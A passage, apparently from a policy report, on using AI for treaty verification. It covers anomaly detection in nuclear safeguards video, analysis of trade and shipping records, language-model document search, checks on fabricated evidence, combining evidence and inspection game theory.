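Here xᵢ is the actual brightness of pixel i, pᵢ is its predicted brightness, and N is the number of pixels. An inspector can use high scores to find the moments to review and a heat map of the differences to locate the change in the picture.

Averaging the squared prediction error over the whole frame can hide a small object. Suppose a frame has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. An unexpected container that covers 400 pixels and differs from the prediction by 0.5 in each gives a mean squared error of 0.0001. A slight flicker of the lights that changes every pixel by 0.02 gives 0.0004. If the software instead counts the pixels that differ by more than 0.3, the container scores 400 and the flicker scores zero.

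Gastelum, Smith and Hamel (2019), in *Detecting Anomalies in Safeguards Surveillance Data*, tried several anomaly scores, including the total error and a count of pixels above a threshold. The scores rose when a container went into a pool, but also when the water rippled, onlookers gathered or a strobe light flashed. Gastelum and colleagues warn that the network's anomalies "might not be the same as safeguards anomalies". An agency can reduce alarms about harmless events by including more ripples and onlookers in the training recordings, but the software will then tend to ignore any activity the agency adds.

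Smith and colleagues trained their network on containers leaving a drying area, then tested it on four departures and three arrivals. It flagged the arrivals as atypical, although the test video included some sequences from the training data. The experiment also illustrates the main weakness of anomaly detection, because a container that left with undeclared material inside would have looked normal. Inspectors would need a radiation measurement or a record of which departures the operator had declared to detect it.

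A group at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has worked on another design, the autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code and then rebuilds them. When trained only on normal recordings, it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the rebuilding error can serve as the anomaly score. For *Application of Deep Learning to Detect Nuclear Material Diversion using Surveillance Video* (2019), Park, Won and colleagues had too little real video from inside a shielded cell, so they produced virtual recordings of a plant that recovers uranium and heavier elements from spent fuel. The error rose when somebody in the simulation diverted material from the sample store.

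In *Optimization of Semi-Supervised Deep Learning Model for Effective and Efficient Surveillance*, Ahn and Park separated appearance from motion, which they measured as the difference between successive frames. They also gave the autoencoder a memory of typical patterns. An ordinary autoencoder can become good enough to rebuild even things it has never seen, and making it rebuild from remembered normal patterns makes this harder.

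The group's newest model has one part that rebuilds the frames and another that predicts the next motion. In *Safeguards-related event detection in surveillance video using semi-supervised learning approach*, Park, Won and Ahn (2025) tested it on their own recordings from a facility related to this kind of fuel processing. It detected every abnormal event without a false alarm, but a short test cannot establish that the false alarm probability is very low. A model that raised no false alarms on 10,000 independent images could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would raise about 22,000 false alarms a year on the roughly 73 million images that the IAEA's cameras would produce at ten-minute intervals.

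### Ordinary acts at unusual times

A model that processes only a few frames at a time cannot distinguish Monday morning from Sunday night. If containers normally leave a drying area on weekday mornings, one that leaves on Sunday night may get the same low anomaly score as the others. Gooding (2025) tries to solve this in *Characterizing Long-Term Behavior Patterns and Anomalies in Surveillance Videos* by analysing the order and timing of events over long periods.

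The method turns each sequence of frames into a one-dimensional time series, a string of numbers that is much easier to compare than video. Clustering then groups similar series so that, for example, every departure of a container gets the same label. Software can search the resulting timeline of labelled events for regular patterns and deviations from them. Gooding describes detecting such long-term anomalies as a significant and unresolved challenge.

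Suppose a plant has recorded 200 legitimate departures, all during working hours. If the schedule stays the same, the chance that the next legitimate departure happens at night is probably below about 1.5%. If a violator would choose the night half the time, a night departure has a likelihood ratio of at least 33. This justifies looking at the video but not accusing anyone, since a delayed truck could also explain the departure. The estimate fails when the schedule changes, for example during a maintenance shutdown.

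A violator could respond by acting only during working hours, so that the remaining trace would be a few extra departures. If departures occur independently at an average of 200 a year, the annual count has a standard deviation of about 14, so five more would not stand out. But if the software matches each departure to a declared transfer, even one extra departure would be left without a match.

### Authentic images and gaps in the record

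These methods all assume that the images are genuine. A recording of normal work, looped in place of the live view, would get a low anomaly score because everything in it is normal. Gastelum and colleagues planned to test their software on such loops, but the main defence against them is in the camera.

Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues write in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that authentication has to confirm that an image came from the expected camera at the expected time and that nobody has changed it. Electronics close to the image sensor add a digital signature, a code calculated from the image and a secret key. If someone alters the image, the signature no longer matches. The electronics sit inside a housing that shows whether anybody has opened it. The IAEA protects its current cameras with three layers of cryptography and several layers of physical protection.

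A signature cannot reveal a change in front of the lens. If someone puts a photograph of the room there, the camera will sign a genuine image of the photograph. One remedy is to install several cameras, each with another in view. Baldwin and colleagues also propose shining spots of light into the scene in an unpredictable sequence and checking that the same sequence appears in the images. Their laboratory model used four lamps of different wavelengths. If each lamp is randomly on or off, there are 16 combinations, and false images have about a one in a million chance of matching five frames in a row.

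Missing images need the same attention as suspicious ones. Software that scores only the images it receives cannot score a gap, so it has to report the gap as a separate event. PNNL, a US national laboratory, points out that a second camera can fill the gap if the first one fails, gets knocked out of position or has its view blocked. If each camera is out of action 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are independent, both will be out at once for less than an hour a year on average. But some failures affect both cameras. Long-lasting batteries keep the IAEA's cameras running through a power cut, but if the room lights go out, both may record only darkness. Inspectors then cannot rely on their previous check of the material and may have to measure it again.

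In January 2026 the IAEA listed faster detection of breaches in its unattended systems among the capabilities it needs outside support for. It also wants future cameras to be capable of surveillance that does not depend on visible images.

### From trials to routine use

Some facilities do not allow images to leave the site, so engineers have to train the software there and leave it there permanently. This is one reason it matters that about 100 local images can be enough. Computing power is also limited because inspectors on site often have only laptops. *Compression-based Analytics for Efficiently Identifying Events that Deviate from Standard Operating Procedures* (Smith, Gooding and colleagues, 2023) presents a lighter form of anomaly detection for such machines. It learns to compress video of normal work into a small file and flags activity that compresses badly. On several sets of surveillance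 video, it performed about as well as leading neural networks while using a fraction of the computing power.

With on-site constraints in mind, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) train a separate model for each camera and area of interest instead of one model for all plants. In their paper, *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, a large pretrained image network extracts features from each image, and a small classifier learns to tell from them whether the area shows relevant activity. To save inspectors' time, the software selects the most useful images for them to label and applies each label to similar images.

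Euratom, which inspects civilian nuclear material in the European Union, is now rolling out this tool. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), it can cut the number of events that need focused manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11 while finding everything that matters. But 11 events are too few to prove a high detection probability. Even if all 11 were relevant and the tool missed none, a tool that detects only 76% of relevant events would do as well about one time in 20. Stronger evidence has to come from the lengthy validation inspectors carry out before using each model. However, validation on past recordings mostly tests whether a model finds declared activity, because confirmed diversions are rare.

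The IAEA's authorised use of deep learning at seven Canadian facilities is the other main example of routine use. Anomaly detection in video, long-term pattern analysis and Baldwin's light signals are still at the research stage and have mostly been tested on staged or simulated events. The IAEA workshop report *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) suggests exploring whether models that handle both images and text could detect unexpected movements with few labelled examples.

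## Sifting trade records, shipping data and online material

Cameras cover plants that a state has declared. A state that builds a secret plant needs pumps, valves, machine tools and special metals. If it buys them abroad, the purchases usually leave records with customs offices, shipping companies and company registers. Intelligence agencies already search such data for illicit procurement. According to Allison and Herzog, these methods advanced after the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer whose network sold enrichment technology abroad.

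### Why single records reveal little

Export controls mostly judge one record at a time. *Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, a study from PNNL, points out that a buyer can therefore buy the necessary goods separately and hide the purchases among thousands of lawful transactions a day. Iraq bought the parts for its separators this way.

Customs codes are too coarse to single out controlled items. WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, explains that a controlled item can be shipped under many codes and that one code can cover several controlled items. Control lists define equipment by technical specifications, which code descriptions rarely include. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* makes the codes more useful by ranking them by how likely trade under each is to be nuclear-relevant.

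Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, used machine learning and conventional statistics to predict proliferation risk from trade data. The most informative trade code was for signalling explosives, followed by inorganic bases and a type of pump. Nuclear reactors and their parts ranked lower. Lee and colleagues conclude that trade data can help predict risk. However, a ranking of codes does not show how many violators a search would find or how many innocent companies it would flag. Few states have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a model may also select codes that just happen to be common in those states' trade.

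### Matching names and addresses

Before analysts can connect purchases, they have to decide which records concern the same company. A company may appear as "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." on one customs form and "Big Tech Electric" on another. One program first picks out pairs of records that share a feature, such as part of a name or a telephone number. A second program then classifies each pair as a match or not.

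In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested this second step on 755,540 pairs from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. In one pair, two men on a Pakistani list had the same name but different fathers and identity numbers. The rule-based matcher gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1.

The rules had an F1 score of 91.3%, compared with 99.0% for the best language model, GPT-4o, and 98.2% for a small open model that an agency could run on its own computers. The F1 scores understate the difference in false alarms because 77% of the pairs were real matches. The published figures imply that the rules wrongly accepted about 61% of the non-matching pairs, compared with about 5% for the small model. The small model missed more real matches, 2.1% compared with 0.6% for the rules.

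An agency would probably see a much lower share of real matches. If 100 of 10,000 candidate pairs were real, the rules would find 99 of them, along with about 6,000 false matches. The small model would find 98, along with about 460 false matches.

Language models did especially poorly on names written in different alphabets, which made up about 4% of the pairs. Since the rules and the models tend to fail on different pairs, an agency could run both and have a person check the disagreements. But neither method would connect a front company to its owner if the two records had nothing visible in common, because the first program would never pair them. The test also did not cover deliberate evasion.

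### From known buyers to unknown ones

*Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year trial by NTI and C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks. The analysts used shipment records that name the sender and recipient. They started with companies that governments had already identified as buying for a nuclear programme. They then found these companies' foreign suppliers and looked for those suppliers' other customers in the same country.

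In Pakistan, a search that started with 55 known companies and about 36,000 shipments identified 3,080 new companies. The US government later added at least six of these to its export control list. Analysts can't investigate all 3,080, so they have to rank them, for example by how many of the suspicious suppliers each company uses. What a shared supplier sells also matters. A shared supplier of office printers means almost nothing, but a shared supplier of a specialised valve with 12 customers worldwide may be worth following up.

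The project also trained a model to recognise shipments by known companies when the name was misspelt, using addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names. During training, the project treated all other shipments as unlabelled, not as innocent, because some might belong to the same companies. The model roughly doubled the number of shipments the analysts could attribute to known companies.

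In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, the model flagged 46, and about an hour of review showed that two were false alarms, a false alarm probability of about 0.03%. The detection probability is unknown, because measuring it would require checking the shipments the model did not flag.

Finding companies that nobody has listed is harder. The project used an autoencoder, a type of network also used to find unusual scenes in camera recordings. Engineers trained it on all shipments except those by companies linked to the weapons programme, then looked for records that it reconstructed poorly. This produced 50 leads from 4.3 million records. The US government later listed four of the 50 companies. A listing is an official judgement and doesn't prove guilt, and the other 46 companies were not necessarily innocent.

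One lead was a company about 30 minutes from an enrichment plant. It had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves and measuring devices, but had no traceable business online or in company registers. A search that started from known companies would have missed it, because it had no recorded trade with any of them. The US later took action against two of its suppliers.

Shipments by undiscovered violators stayed in the autoencoder's "normal" training data, so it may have learned to rebuild them well. It had also never seen the known companies' shipments, which may be part of the reason it rebuilt them badly. That would make it look better at recognising proliferation than it is.

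Other anomaly detectors raise far more alarms. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) searched 100,000 records for signs of trade that might breach the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its method combined unusual prices, very large shipments and vague descriptions into a score. It gave 1,288 shipments high priority, but that count does not show how many were illegal. At that rate, the 4.3 million records would have produced about 55,000 leads instead of 50.

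Analysts can also compare whole trade networks. PNNL's software draws each company as a point and each shipment as a line, then estimates how many changes would turn one network into another. If a government blacklists a front company and its owners replace it, the pattern of suppliers and customers may stay the same even though the names change. An ordinary importer with several branches could have the same pattern, so a match only justifies a closer look at the goods.

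### Goods that make sense together

A set of purchases can reveal more than any one of them. OCCRP's *EU Citizen's Company Sent Sanctioned Equipment to Russian Defense Firms* describes deliveries of computer-controlled lathes, a heat-treatment furnace, a hydraulic press and other machinery to Russian plants. Each has ordinary uses, but an expert told the journalists that together they were "not a random basket of ordinary industrial goods".

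Such a combination can be more common than it seems, because companies in the same trade often buy the same machines. Suppose a country has 100,000 importers and 2% of them buy each of five kinds of machine. If the purchases were independent, there would be only about one chance in 3,000 that any importer bought all five. But if 200 of the importers are metalworking shops that each have a 50% chance of buying each machine, about six of them will buy the full set for lawful reasons. The analyst should therefore compare a suspicious company with others in the same trade and look for an item that those companies rarely need.

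Engineers should also specify the combinations in advance, based on what a prohibited process requires. A list of 100 items contains about 75 million sets of five, and a program that searched all of them would find many strange ones by chance.

Errors in classifying single items also cause errors in detecting combinations of them. The journalists' organisation CORRECTIV used a model with an F1 score of about 0.74 to rate the risk that traded items had military uses. If the model's precision and recall were equal, it would miss about one risky item in four. If its errors were also independent, it would recognise all five items in a set of risky items only 22% of the time. A rule that required at least four of the five would recognise 61% of the sets but raise more false alarms.

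### Comparing reported exports with reported imports

Customs offices at both ends of a shipment should record it. If Austria reports exporting $10 million of a product to Armenia, but Armenia reports importing only $4 million of it from Austria, the rest may have gone somewhere else.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, used this comparison to study trade with Russia and nearby countries. After the 2022 sanctions, EU and UK exports to Russia more than halved, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply. About half of the abnormal exports to these three countries in 2022–23 never appeared in the countries' import records. These goods were supposed to pass through Russia but had apparently stayed there.

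Such gaps also have innocent causes, such as late arrivals, freight costs and careless records. Chupilkin and colleagues therefore compared sanctioned goods with other goods, the months before the sanctions with the months after, and these destinations with the rest of the world. The comparison over time removes any constant error in Armenia's records, and the comparison between sanctioned and other goods removes any worsening that affected all goods at once. After these comparisons, they found that sanctioned goods were 30–50% more likely to go missing.

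The method is much better at detecting large-scale diversion than small secret purchases. Suppose the monthly gap for a product normally varies with a standard deviation of $500,000. One missing machine tool worth $200,000 would change the gap by only 0.4 standard deviations, far too little to notice. Diversion may also leave no gap if the exporter describes the goods as something else. For example, an exporter could declare sanctioned non-medical X-ray machines as dental ones, which were exempt.

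The comparison also requires both countries to publish their records. Russia has stopped publishing its overall customs data, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2026). Its trading partners' records can partly replace that data, but they do not cover goods that a partner also wants to hide.

### Tracking ships

Shipping data can link purchases when company names do not. Arterburn and colleagues' analysts noticed that several flagged shipments in the weekly batch had arrived on the same vessel. They examined everything else the vessel had carried and sent a report within two days of the goods' arrival.

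Large ships on international voyages have to carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) notes that crews can deliberately hide a vessel from the system and that reception worsens where traffic is dense. A gap in the data is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. A crew can also broadcast a false position, which leaves no gap.

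Software can check AIS messages against radar satellite images. It uses each ship's last messages to predict where the ship should be when the satellite passes, then looks for a ship in the image within a permitted distance of that position. A ship with no matching message may have its transponder off, while a message with no matching ship may contain a false position.

Matching is harder in crowded seas. With a permitted distance of 2 km, the search area is about 13 km². If there is one ship per 1,000 km², the area will rarely contain another ship. In a strait with one ship per 10 km², it will contain 1.3 others on average, so the software often cannot distinguish between them. Long gaps in a ship's signal cause the same problem in open water. After six hours without a signal, a ship that travels at 12 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 56,000 km², which would contain about 56 other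 ships at one ship per 1,000 km².

*DarkVesselNet* (2026) recommends that software report all plausible matches in such cases instead of forcing one. It also recommends measuring false alarms near the shore separately, because detectors behave differently there. The system handles gaps but not false positions, which require checks on whether a ship's identity and movements are consistent. For example, two messages sent an hour apart from positions 200 km apart imply a speed of 108 knots, which no cargo ship can reach. A careful forger would broadcast a believable route, which only an independent observation of the claimed position would expose.

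Many small boats are not required to carry AIS, so their absence from the data is normal. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates a ship's size from the radar image, which helps to pick out ships large enough to need a transponder. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) uses radio signals that satellites pick up from ships, since a ship with its transponder off may still use its navigation radar. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) ran its detection software on the satellite, which could shorten the wait before another sensor takes a closer look. None of these methods can show what is in a ship's containers.

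### Searching documents with language models

Tenders, technical papers, company websites and job advertisements can show what a purchase was for, but they may be in any language. A common type of search program converts every document and the analyst's question into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. It retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and a language model then translates them, extracts names and dates, and writes a summary with references.

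A model can also read the whole collection at once and choose the relevant document. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using small models of the same size.

| Documents in the collection | Model reads everything | Search by similar numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

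*Share of questions for which the first choice was the right document, from Gollapudi and colleagues.*

The score of MSA-4B, a language model about seven times larger, also fell, from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16.0% with 10,000.

One cause is what Gollapudi and colleagues call attention dilution. A language model divides a fixed amount of attention among everything it reads. If the right document gets 1,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant one, it receives 67% of the attention among 500 documents but only 9% among 10,000. In one layer of their model, the right document's share fell from 91% to 1%. The small model's result for 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20.0% when they both adjusted the calculation for the size of the collection and reduced the number of documents that compete for attention in the middle layers.

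The larger collections also contained more documents that closely resembled the right one. The 10,000-document collection had 24 such lookalikes for each question, while the 500-document collection averaged about one for every four questions. This probably explains much of the decline in the conventional search, which does not suffer from attention dilution. A violator could create the same difficulty by surrounding a revealing document with similar harmless ones.

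An agency could divide 10,000 documents into 20 groups of 500, have the model choose the best one in each group and give the 20 choices to an analyst. The choices would have a good chance of including the right document, though somewhat less than 95% because each group would contain about one lookalike. In verification, however, there is often no right document to find. Every question in the test had an answer, so the results don't show how often a model would present a harmless document as evidence of a violation.

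A model that finds the right document may still fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that two older open models solved fewer problems when the input was long, even when they had retrieved all the evidence. Much of the decline came within the first 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Training can help. *RecaLLM* (2026) trained a model to recall the relevant passages explicitly while it reasoned, which raised its score on one long-document task from 7.5% to 86.3%.

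A model's references need a separate check. In *LC-Eval* (2025), a test in English and Arabic, one model was better than several others at extracting relationships but often failed to name the document they came from. An agency can require an exact quotation in the original language for every claim and use a simple text search to confirm that the quotation appears in the cited document. An analyst who reads that language should check the translation before the agency relies on it.

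### Fabricated text and images

In *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (2019), Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues warned that open sources could introduce false information and contain much more noise than useful analysis. Language models and image generators have since made false information and noise far easier to produce. A violator could fabricate evidence of activity at the wrong site, or publish accusations that are easy to disprove so that people stop believing the true ones.

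Removing copies reduces the volume first. Software can break each text into overlapping five-word phrases and calculate

similarity = phrases in both texts / distinct phrases in either text

If two posts each contain 100 distinct phrases and share 80 of them, they have 120 distinct phrases between them, and their similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. Two independently written posts would share very few. A language model can easily reword a text to avoid this test, so the software should also group items that make the same specific claim about a place, date or person. Image fingerprints that survive cropping and compression can be used to group copies of the same picture.

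Analysts then trace each group back to its earliest known source. Suppose 600 posts report a secret laboratory, and removing copies leaves 40 texts. If 35 of these rely on one anonymous account, four on a news article that quotes the same account, and one on a resident's own photograph, there are at most two independent sources. Different account names do not prove independence, because one organisation can run many accounts. An agency should ask how each source could have known about the activity, and should not treat a large number of posts as confirmation.

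The photograph itself needs a check of place and time. Analysts can compare buildings and hills with satellite images, and the weather with local records. Shadows give a more exact test:

shadow length = object height / tan(height of the sun in degrees)

At 60° north, the midday sun in late December is about 6.6° above the horizon, so a 10 m mast on flat ground casts a shadow about 86 m long. A photo in which the mast's shadow is 10 m long cannot have been taken there on that date. A correct shadow proves much less, since a careful forger can calculate it too. Better checks are to obtain the original file and to compare the scene with a satellite image bought directly from the operator. Archived material from before the dispute is also valuable, because fewer people had a reason to fake it.

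### Biological weapons as the hard case

These methods work best when some purchases or documents make little sense without a prohibited purpose. In biology, the same fermenters, filters and freezers can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons programme. Suppose 90% of secret weapons programmes and 60% of lawful vaccine makers would buy a certain machine. The purchase would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and flagging it would raise 6,000 false alarms among 10,000 lawful vaccine makers. Tracking more types of equipment helps little if lawful factories need them too.

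Accounting for material is also much less useful for microbes than for plutonium, because a small sample can grow into a large stock. A laboratory in an ordinary building would not stand out in a satellite image either.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no independent inspection body to verify compliance (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and develop an AI verification system for it. He did not explain in the speech what data the system would analyse or how it would distinguish lawful from prohibited work.

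More than a year later, the convention still lacks an inspection body. Political attention has turned partly to the related problem of AI being used to create biological weapons. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* argued in September 2026 that the American and Chinese presidents had an opportunity to start work on this problem. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on such uses of AI "disconnected from reality". That criticism concerns limits on AI, so it does not settle whether AI could help verify the existing ban. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the convention must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. Covering these threats would add many more lawful laboratories and companies to any search.

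AI could still help by comparing what a facility buys, publishes and hires for with what its government says the facility does. If a plant declares a small output of animal vaccine but buys ten times the supplies it should need, the difference is worth asking about. The plant may be building up stocks, wasting material or keeping a new product secret from competitors, so someone has to be able to request an explanation and, if necessary, visit.

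The IAEA has procedures for both, but an AI system for the convention would send its alarms to governments that may distrust each other and whoever built the software. States could first test the system at volunteered facilities whose work outside experts have confirmed. This would measure the probability of a false alarm before any accusation depended on it, but it would not show how well the system detects a real weapons programme.

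## Combining evidence and choosing where to inspect

New construction, disturbed ground and an unusual purchase at a plant may each have an innocent explanation. Before an agency asks for access, it has to judge how strong the evidence is when combined. It then has to divide a small number of inspectors among many sites, knowing that a violator may try to predict where they will go.

### Adding up weak evidence

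Suppose one in 1,000 plants of a certain type hides prohibited work, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 999. At one plant, satellite photographs show new construction, with a likelihood ratio of 20. Radar shows disturbed ground, with a ratio of 10, and a trade record has a ratio of 5. If the three sources are independent, the agency can multiply the ratios:

odds of a violation = 1/999 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000/999

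That is a probability of about 50%, although none of the three pieces of evidence alone would have raised it above 2%. But if the radar detected the same construction as the photographs, it adds no new evidence, so its ratio is 1. The odds are then 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The correct ratio for the radar alarm is its probability at a violating plant *that already has a photo alarm*, divided by its probability at an innocent plant that already has one. An agency can estimate the second probability from plants it has good reason to think innocent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 such plants have a photo alarm and 500 have a radar alarm. If the alarms were independent, about 10 plants would have both. If the agency finds 80 instead, the radar responds to 40% of innocent plants with a photo alarm. If it responds to 50% of violating plants with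 a photo alarm, its ratio is 50/40, or 1.25 instead of 10, and the three sources together give a probability of 11%.

The agency can then look for the shared cause. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 plants are putting up ordinary buildings, which set off the photo alarm half the time and the radar alarm 40% of the time. This construction would account for all 80 double alarms. Analysts can draw such causes and their effects as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which observations influence each other and how strongly. They should compare a suspicious plant with others under construction. Two alarms at a plant with no ordinary building work would be much stronger evidence. Analysts can likewise check online reports for a shared cause by tracing copies to a common origin.

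The agency can hardly measure how alarms overlap at violating plants, because it knows of so few. It can show how much the overlap matters by reporting a range, here from 9% if the radar adds nothing to 50% if it is independent of the other evidence. It also has to include evidence against a violation. A result with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 would reduce the 50% to 17%.

With a base rate of one in 10,000, the same three independent sources would give only a 9% probability of prohibited activity. Governments will disagree about the base rate, so an agency should report the combined likelihood ratio separately and let each government apply it to its own estimate.

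Repeated readings from one instrument may also depend on each other. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter outside a data centre whose operator was secretly training an AI model. The best disguise hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false alarm probability of 0.1% per run. Combining weak readings clearly helped, but less than it would have if they had been independent. With independent readings, a 27% chance of an alarm in each of the day's 288 windows would produce about 78 alarms, so almost no run would have escaped. The runs that did escape were probably well hidden all day.

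### Using one alarm to direct another sensor

After an alarm, the most useful source for an agency to consult next is one that would give different results under the explanations that remain. If photographs and radar both show construction, a sharper photograph of the site may add little. A thermal image taken after the building is finished could show whether the equipment inside gives off more heat than the declared work should.

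When electricity companies look for theft, they use one measurement to decide where to make another. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, searched for illegal cannabis farms that were stealing about 850 GWh a year. Parshall puts the number of farms at about 4,000 at the peak, each using 20–40 kW. The company compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, much as inspectors compare the two sides of a material balance. A gap showed that somebody on that part of the network was taking power, and balances from about 9,000 devices let the company estimate where. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

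An agency can rank suspicious sites by the chance of finding a violation per day of work. If one site has a 10% probability of a violation and takes ten days to inspect, that is 1% per day. A site with a 4% probability that takes two days works out to 2% per day, so inspectors should go there first. The ranking should also account for how quickly the evidence may disappear.

Directing people in this way can make sources of evidence depend on each other. An analyst who knows that a plant has triggered an alarm may read an ambiguous image of the plant as confirmation. The agency can reduce this risk by mixing the image with others of plants without alarms and not telling the analyst which is which.

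The ranking also makes inspectors predictable. If a state learns that inspectors visit only sites with alarms, it can put its prohibited work wherever the sensors are weakest. To choose sites well against such a state, inspectors need a model of how it will respond.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party that plans strategically and may break the rules. A simple version has one site and one possible visit. Suppose a visit always finds a violation if there is one, and the two sides value the outcomes as follows.

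| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −21, state −4 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −100, state +1 |

No fixed pair of choices by the inspector and the state is stable. If the inspector never visits, the state will violate, which gives the inspector a reason to visit. Once the inspector visits, the state does better to comply. But if the state always complies, the inspector can save the cost of visiting, and the cycle starts again.

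The inspector solves this by choosing at random whether to visit. If the probability of a visit is q, the state's expected payoff from a violation is (1 − q) × 1 − q × 4, which is zero when q is 20%. The state is then indifferent between violating and complying. It violates with a probability of 1 in 80, which makes the inspector indifferent between visiting and staying away. The inspector's average payoff is −1.25.

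The same calculation gives a general condition, which Parshall takes from a textbook by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. A rational state complies if

probability of being caught > gain / (gain + penalty)

This is also why announcing the strategy helps. Suppose the inspector commits to visiting with 21% probability. Violating is now worse for the state than complying, so it complies, and the inspector's average result improves from −1.25 to −0.21. The inspector visits about as often as before, and nearly all the benefit comes from the change in the state's behaviour. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, call this the inspector-leadership principle. They apply it to inspections that can produce false alarms and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party will comply.

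The inspector should announce the probability of a visit but keep the dates secret. The announcement has to be credible, because once the state complies, the inspector is tempted to save money by skipping visits. To make it credible, the inspector could draw the dates at random, leave a sealed list of them with a third party and open it at the end of the year.

Deterrence works only if the penalty is large enough compared with the gain. If a state values a secret weapon at 100 and the penalty is still 4, the probability of being caught would have to exceed 96% to deter it. Governments would then get more from raising the penalty or reducing the state's reasons to want the weapon than from a few extra visits. Nobody knows these values precisely, so an agency should check whether its plan still works if the gain is several times larger than it estimated.

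### Where and when to visit

Suppose an inspector can visit one of two sites. A visit would find a violation 90% of the time at site A but only 45% of the time at site B, which is harder to search. If both sites look equally suspicious, an inspector who ranks them by expected finds will always visit A, so the state will use B. The best plan is to visit B more often, even though a visit there is less likely to succeed. Visiting A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time gives a 30% chance of detecting a violation at either site.

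*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) examines how an inspector should divide a fixed effort among several independent parties, and how much effort would deter them all. In the simplest case, suppose each of ten states complies if it faces at least a 20% chance of detection, and a visit finds a violation 80% of the time. Each state then needs a 25% chance of a visit, so the inspector needs an average of 2.5 visits per period. If the inspector has only one visit and spreads the risk evenly, each state faces an 8% chance of detection and none is deterred. Concentrating on four states would deter those four, but the other six would know they would not be inspected, and such a policy may be politically impossible.

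Fixed quotas create a problem with timing. Suppose an inspector has one visit to make in two months, and the state can see whether it has happened. The state loses 1 if it is caught violating and gains 1 if it violates undetected. If the visit comes in the first month, the state can violate safely in the second. If the inspector visits in the first month with probability p, a state that violates immediately gains 1 − 2p on average. A state that waits until the second month, and violates only if the visit has already happened, gains p on average. The inspector's best choice is to make these equal by setting p to one third, but the state still gains one third on average.

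An inspector who instead decides each month by tossing a coin also makes one visit every two months on average. But the state faces a 50% chance of detection whenever it acts, and its average gain is zero. The agency needs a flexible budget for this, since it will sometimes make two visits in a two-month period and sometimes none. An annual limit like the one in New START has the same weakness as the fixed quota once the inspecting side has used up its visits.

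Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied the timing of inspections at two types of nuclear facility in Europe, where some unannounced visits were due to replace scheduled ones. They calculated how the expected time to detection depends on the number of visits and the chance that a visit misses a violation. An agency can often trade the number of visits against their reliability. Suppose inspectors choose at random each month whether to visit, and the violation continues until they detect it. Four visits a year, each with a 90% chance of detection, and six visits, each with a 60% chance, both take an average of 3.3 months to detect it, so the better choice is whichever costs less.

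### How many items to check

Inspectors who have arrived at a store of nuclear material face the same kind of choice on a smaller scale. If the store has N containers and inspectors pick n at random, a falsified container escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If D containers are falsified, all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of a miss, gives

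n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

If 10 of 200 containers are falsified and the accepted miss probability is 5%, n is about 52. The approximation slightly overestimates the sample size needed, since the exact chance of missing all ten with a sample of 52 is 4.5%.

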